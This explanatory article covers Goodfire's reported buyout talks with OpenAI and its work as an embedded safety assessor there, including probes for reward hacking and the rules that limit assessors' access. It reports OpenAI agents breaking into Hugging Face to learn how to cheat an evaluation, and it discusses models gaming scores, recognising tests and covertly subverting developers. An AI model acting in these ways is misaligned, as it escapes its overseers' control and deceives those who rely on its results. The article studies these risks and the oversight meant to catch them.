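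They also used neurons to examine models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped explain how. A classifier can detect that a model no longer answers a dangerous question, but developers have to examine its neurons or other internals to find out whether it still holds the answer. Neurons have the advantage that developers can use them without first training a new tool or collecting labelled examples.

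## November 2026: OpenAI's buyout talks and the work inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI announced the same day that Goodfire was one of four outside groups that would work inside the company and assess the safety of its models.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire came from security breaches that its own AI agents had caused inside and outside the company. Over the summer, as staff tried to understand how the breaches had happened, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, rather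 than seeking money or intellectual property.

A company can read the logs of such an attack to learn what its agents did, but the logs are less useful for working out why training produced agents inclined to do it. Goodfire offers to answer that kind of question. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, and the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership". They led to something close to a partnership.

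In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the reported explanation that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. Goodfire may have thought it would do more good by working with many companies than by belonging to one, or its owners may have expected the shares to be worth more later. A public benefit corporation's directors have some freedom to act on either reason.

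The agreement is better established than the talks. OpenAI published it and Goodfire announced it, but the price and the refusal come from press reports about private negotiations.

Even if the figure is right, it isn't a new valuation of Goodfire, because OpenAI only explored paying it. An acquisition price can also cover things that investors in a funding round don't buy, such as control, keeping the company away from competitors, or bonuses for staff who stay. For example, if $1.5 billion of a $5 billion deal went to such bonuses, shareholders would receive $3.5 billion.

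Still, it was a lot of money to refuse. If the February valuation was post-money, that round's investors bought 12% of Goodfire. In a sale at the full $5 billion, their stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what they paid less than a year before.

### What Goodfire does at OpenAI

OpenAI calls the four groups "embedded assessors". The other three are Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour.

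The argument for putting assessors inside a lab is that testing a finished model comes too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model's weights that the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and that such tests could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the company uses a model.

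Apollo also mentions evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Interpretability can help here because researchers with access to a model's activations can suppress this ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

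Goodfire is to send interpretability researchers and use its platform to analyse the models' internals. OpenAI says the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment".

Goodfire's earlier research suggests how the monitoring could work. In September, the company reported finding a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire built probes to detect the signal and says they are efficient enough for real-time use at scale. Researchers could apply similar probes to successive checkpoints during a training run and watch for changes.

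A probe can be useful for this even if it is unreliable on single cases. Suppose it catches 57% of cheating and falsely flags 2% of honest attempts, roughly like the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*. If a model cheats in 1% of 100,000 attempts, the probe flags 570 cheats and 1,980 honest attempts, so most of the flags are false. If cheating rises to 3% by a later checkpoint, total flags rise from 2,550 to 3,650. That is a clear increase, and the researchers can then read a sample of the flagged attempts to investigate.

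But the probe may become less accurate as training goes on, so the researchers would have to keep checking it against attempts they had labelled another way.

With access to OpenAI's training data and checkpoints, Goodfire could try to debug models by finding what caused a behaviour, as it did when it traced the Olmo models' harmful responses to a small part of their preference data. But in reinforcement learning the cause may be a badly designed task or reward, and there may be no fixed set of examples to remove.

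OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, which they are to use to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

The other assessors' work is closer to inspection. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

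### The rules for assessors

In September, OpenAI had set out what it wanted from outside assessors. It named four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's November announcement added protocols on scope, secure work on site, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

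The other assessors' published terms show how such rules work in practice, although Goodfire's may differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, for a six-week project starting in early December.

Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

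The team works at OpenAI, on devices the company provides. OpenAI must approve each member beforehand and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This screening protects OpenAI's secrets, but it also gives the company some say over who inspects it.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee.

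Apollo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish anything based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so, but it may not be able to tell them what the information was.

OpenAI also requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and has rules on cooling-off periods. In other industries, a cooling-off period usually makes people wait before taking a job where their inside knowledge or connections would be a problem, such as one with a competitor. Such rules can deal with individual researchers who change employers, but they are less suited to conflicts that involve the whole company, as some of Goodfire's do.

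OpenAI reads Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce keeps editorial control. The committee receives the complete version. Apollo's terms allow redactions of confidential evidence, but do not allow a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable.

Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. It can accept this because some of the models it is testing are already public. A similar rule would restrict Goodfire much more, because a model in training is unreleased. If Goodfire found a problem during training, it might have to wait for the model's release to describe it, and might never be able to if OpenAI abandoned the model because of that problem.

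### The argument over access

Altman had promised more than this. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, he said OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable, and Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff matter because they show outsiders what they are missing. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's pre-approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

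OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, was not persuaded. He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had started the programme at all and thought it had picked four good partners, but he agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a different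 agreement, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz found that claim plausible.

The dispute continued into December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo has six people and four months for the project. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definitive result.

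Narrow access is a bigger problem for Apollo's task than for Goodfire's. Apollo has to assess, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single attempt in records it never saw would make that claim false. Goodfire can do useful work with one training run by finding the cause of one unwanted behavior. But its findings would be about only that run, so OpenAI couldn't fairly use them as evidence that its other models are safe.

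### Goodfire's conflicts of interest

Goodfire is supposed to help OpenAI improve and assess its models. Mowshowitz thought its role looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he welcomed the extra help with interpretability. Korbak's description of someone hired for a specific job also fits Goodfire better than it fits the others.

There is a good case for combining the two roles during training. A researcher who finds that a model has started to cheat should tell the people running the training immediately, rather than months later in a public report, so they can fix the task before the cheating spreads. But if someone later asked Goodfire whether the model was safe, it would be judging a model it had helped repair, using tools it sells. If those tools found nothing wrong, Goodfire would have a commercial reason to conclude that the repair had worked rather than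 that the tools had missed something.

OpenAI could also accidentally spoil Goodfire's probes as a held-out test by adjusting its training until the probes stop firing. It could reduce both problems by having people who hadn't worked on the training run do a final check with other tools.

The buyout talks add another conflict of interest, because a company that has discussed a sale worth billions of dollars might hesitate to embarrass the possible buyer, particularly if the talks could resume. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence, but the evidence is weaker because the public doesn't know whether Goodfire objected to the buyer or only to the price. Mowshowitz invites readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

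Anthropic's investment in Goodfire creates a different worry, since Goodfire's researchers may see checkpoints, code and training data that OpenAI would never show a competitor. Owning shares doesn't entitle Anthropic to any of this, and on-site work, screening and confidentiality rules are sensible protections against leaks. But they don't remove Anthropic's financial interest, because it could gain as a competitor from a damaging finding about OpenAI and as a shareholder from anything that makes Goodfire more valuable, including a satisfied customer. These two interests don't necessarily cancel out.

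Having several assessors helps because METR, which is examining a large training run, may notice problems that Goodfire misses or plays down. However, of the four assignments, OpenAI describes only Goodfire's mainly in terms of model internals. If Goodfire says that a feature represents deception, or that deception has disappeared from a model, the other assessors may be unable to check. OpenAI could let another interpretability group repeat part of the analysis on the same checkpoints. If it doesn't, publishing the methods and their error rates would still let outsiders try the methods on open models.

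### Whether frontier labs will pay for this

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the project, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens for them. Goodfire earns its revenue from this kind of work, so these arrangements are weak evidence about its own. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, as quoted by Mowshowitz, doesn't make clear whether Goodfire is paid. Mowshowitz had the impression that the job was "contract work", but he gave no fee.

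Neel Nanda, who had doubts about selling to frontier labs, had guessed that a lab would pay at most $25 million for Goodfire's research. OpenAI reportedly considered paying $5 billion, 200 times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair to Nanda, because OpenAI would also have got the staff, the software and every future discovery. But the price suggests that OpenAI didn't think it could easily build the same expertise alone.

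Goodfire's researchers will also work inside OpenAI, which removes much of the engineering obstacle that Nanda saw for an outside company. The arrangement could still end as he predicted, with OpenAI's researchers learning the methods and then continuing without Goodfire. Those researchers are well placed to learn because OpenAI has made them the main audience.

It is also hard to tell how much ordinary demand the agreement reflects. OpenAI had just had a summer of security breaches, and Altman had publicly promised to let evaluators in. A lab under less pressure might have been less interested. Transluce and OpenAI already plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI paid to renew its agreement with Goodfire after its researchers had seen the results, that would be better evidence of a market than the $5 billion figure.
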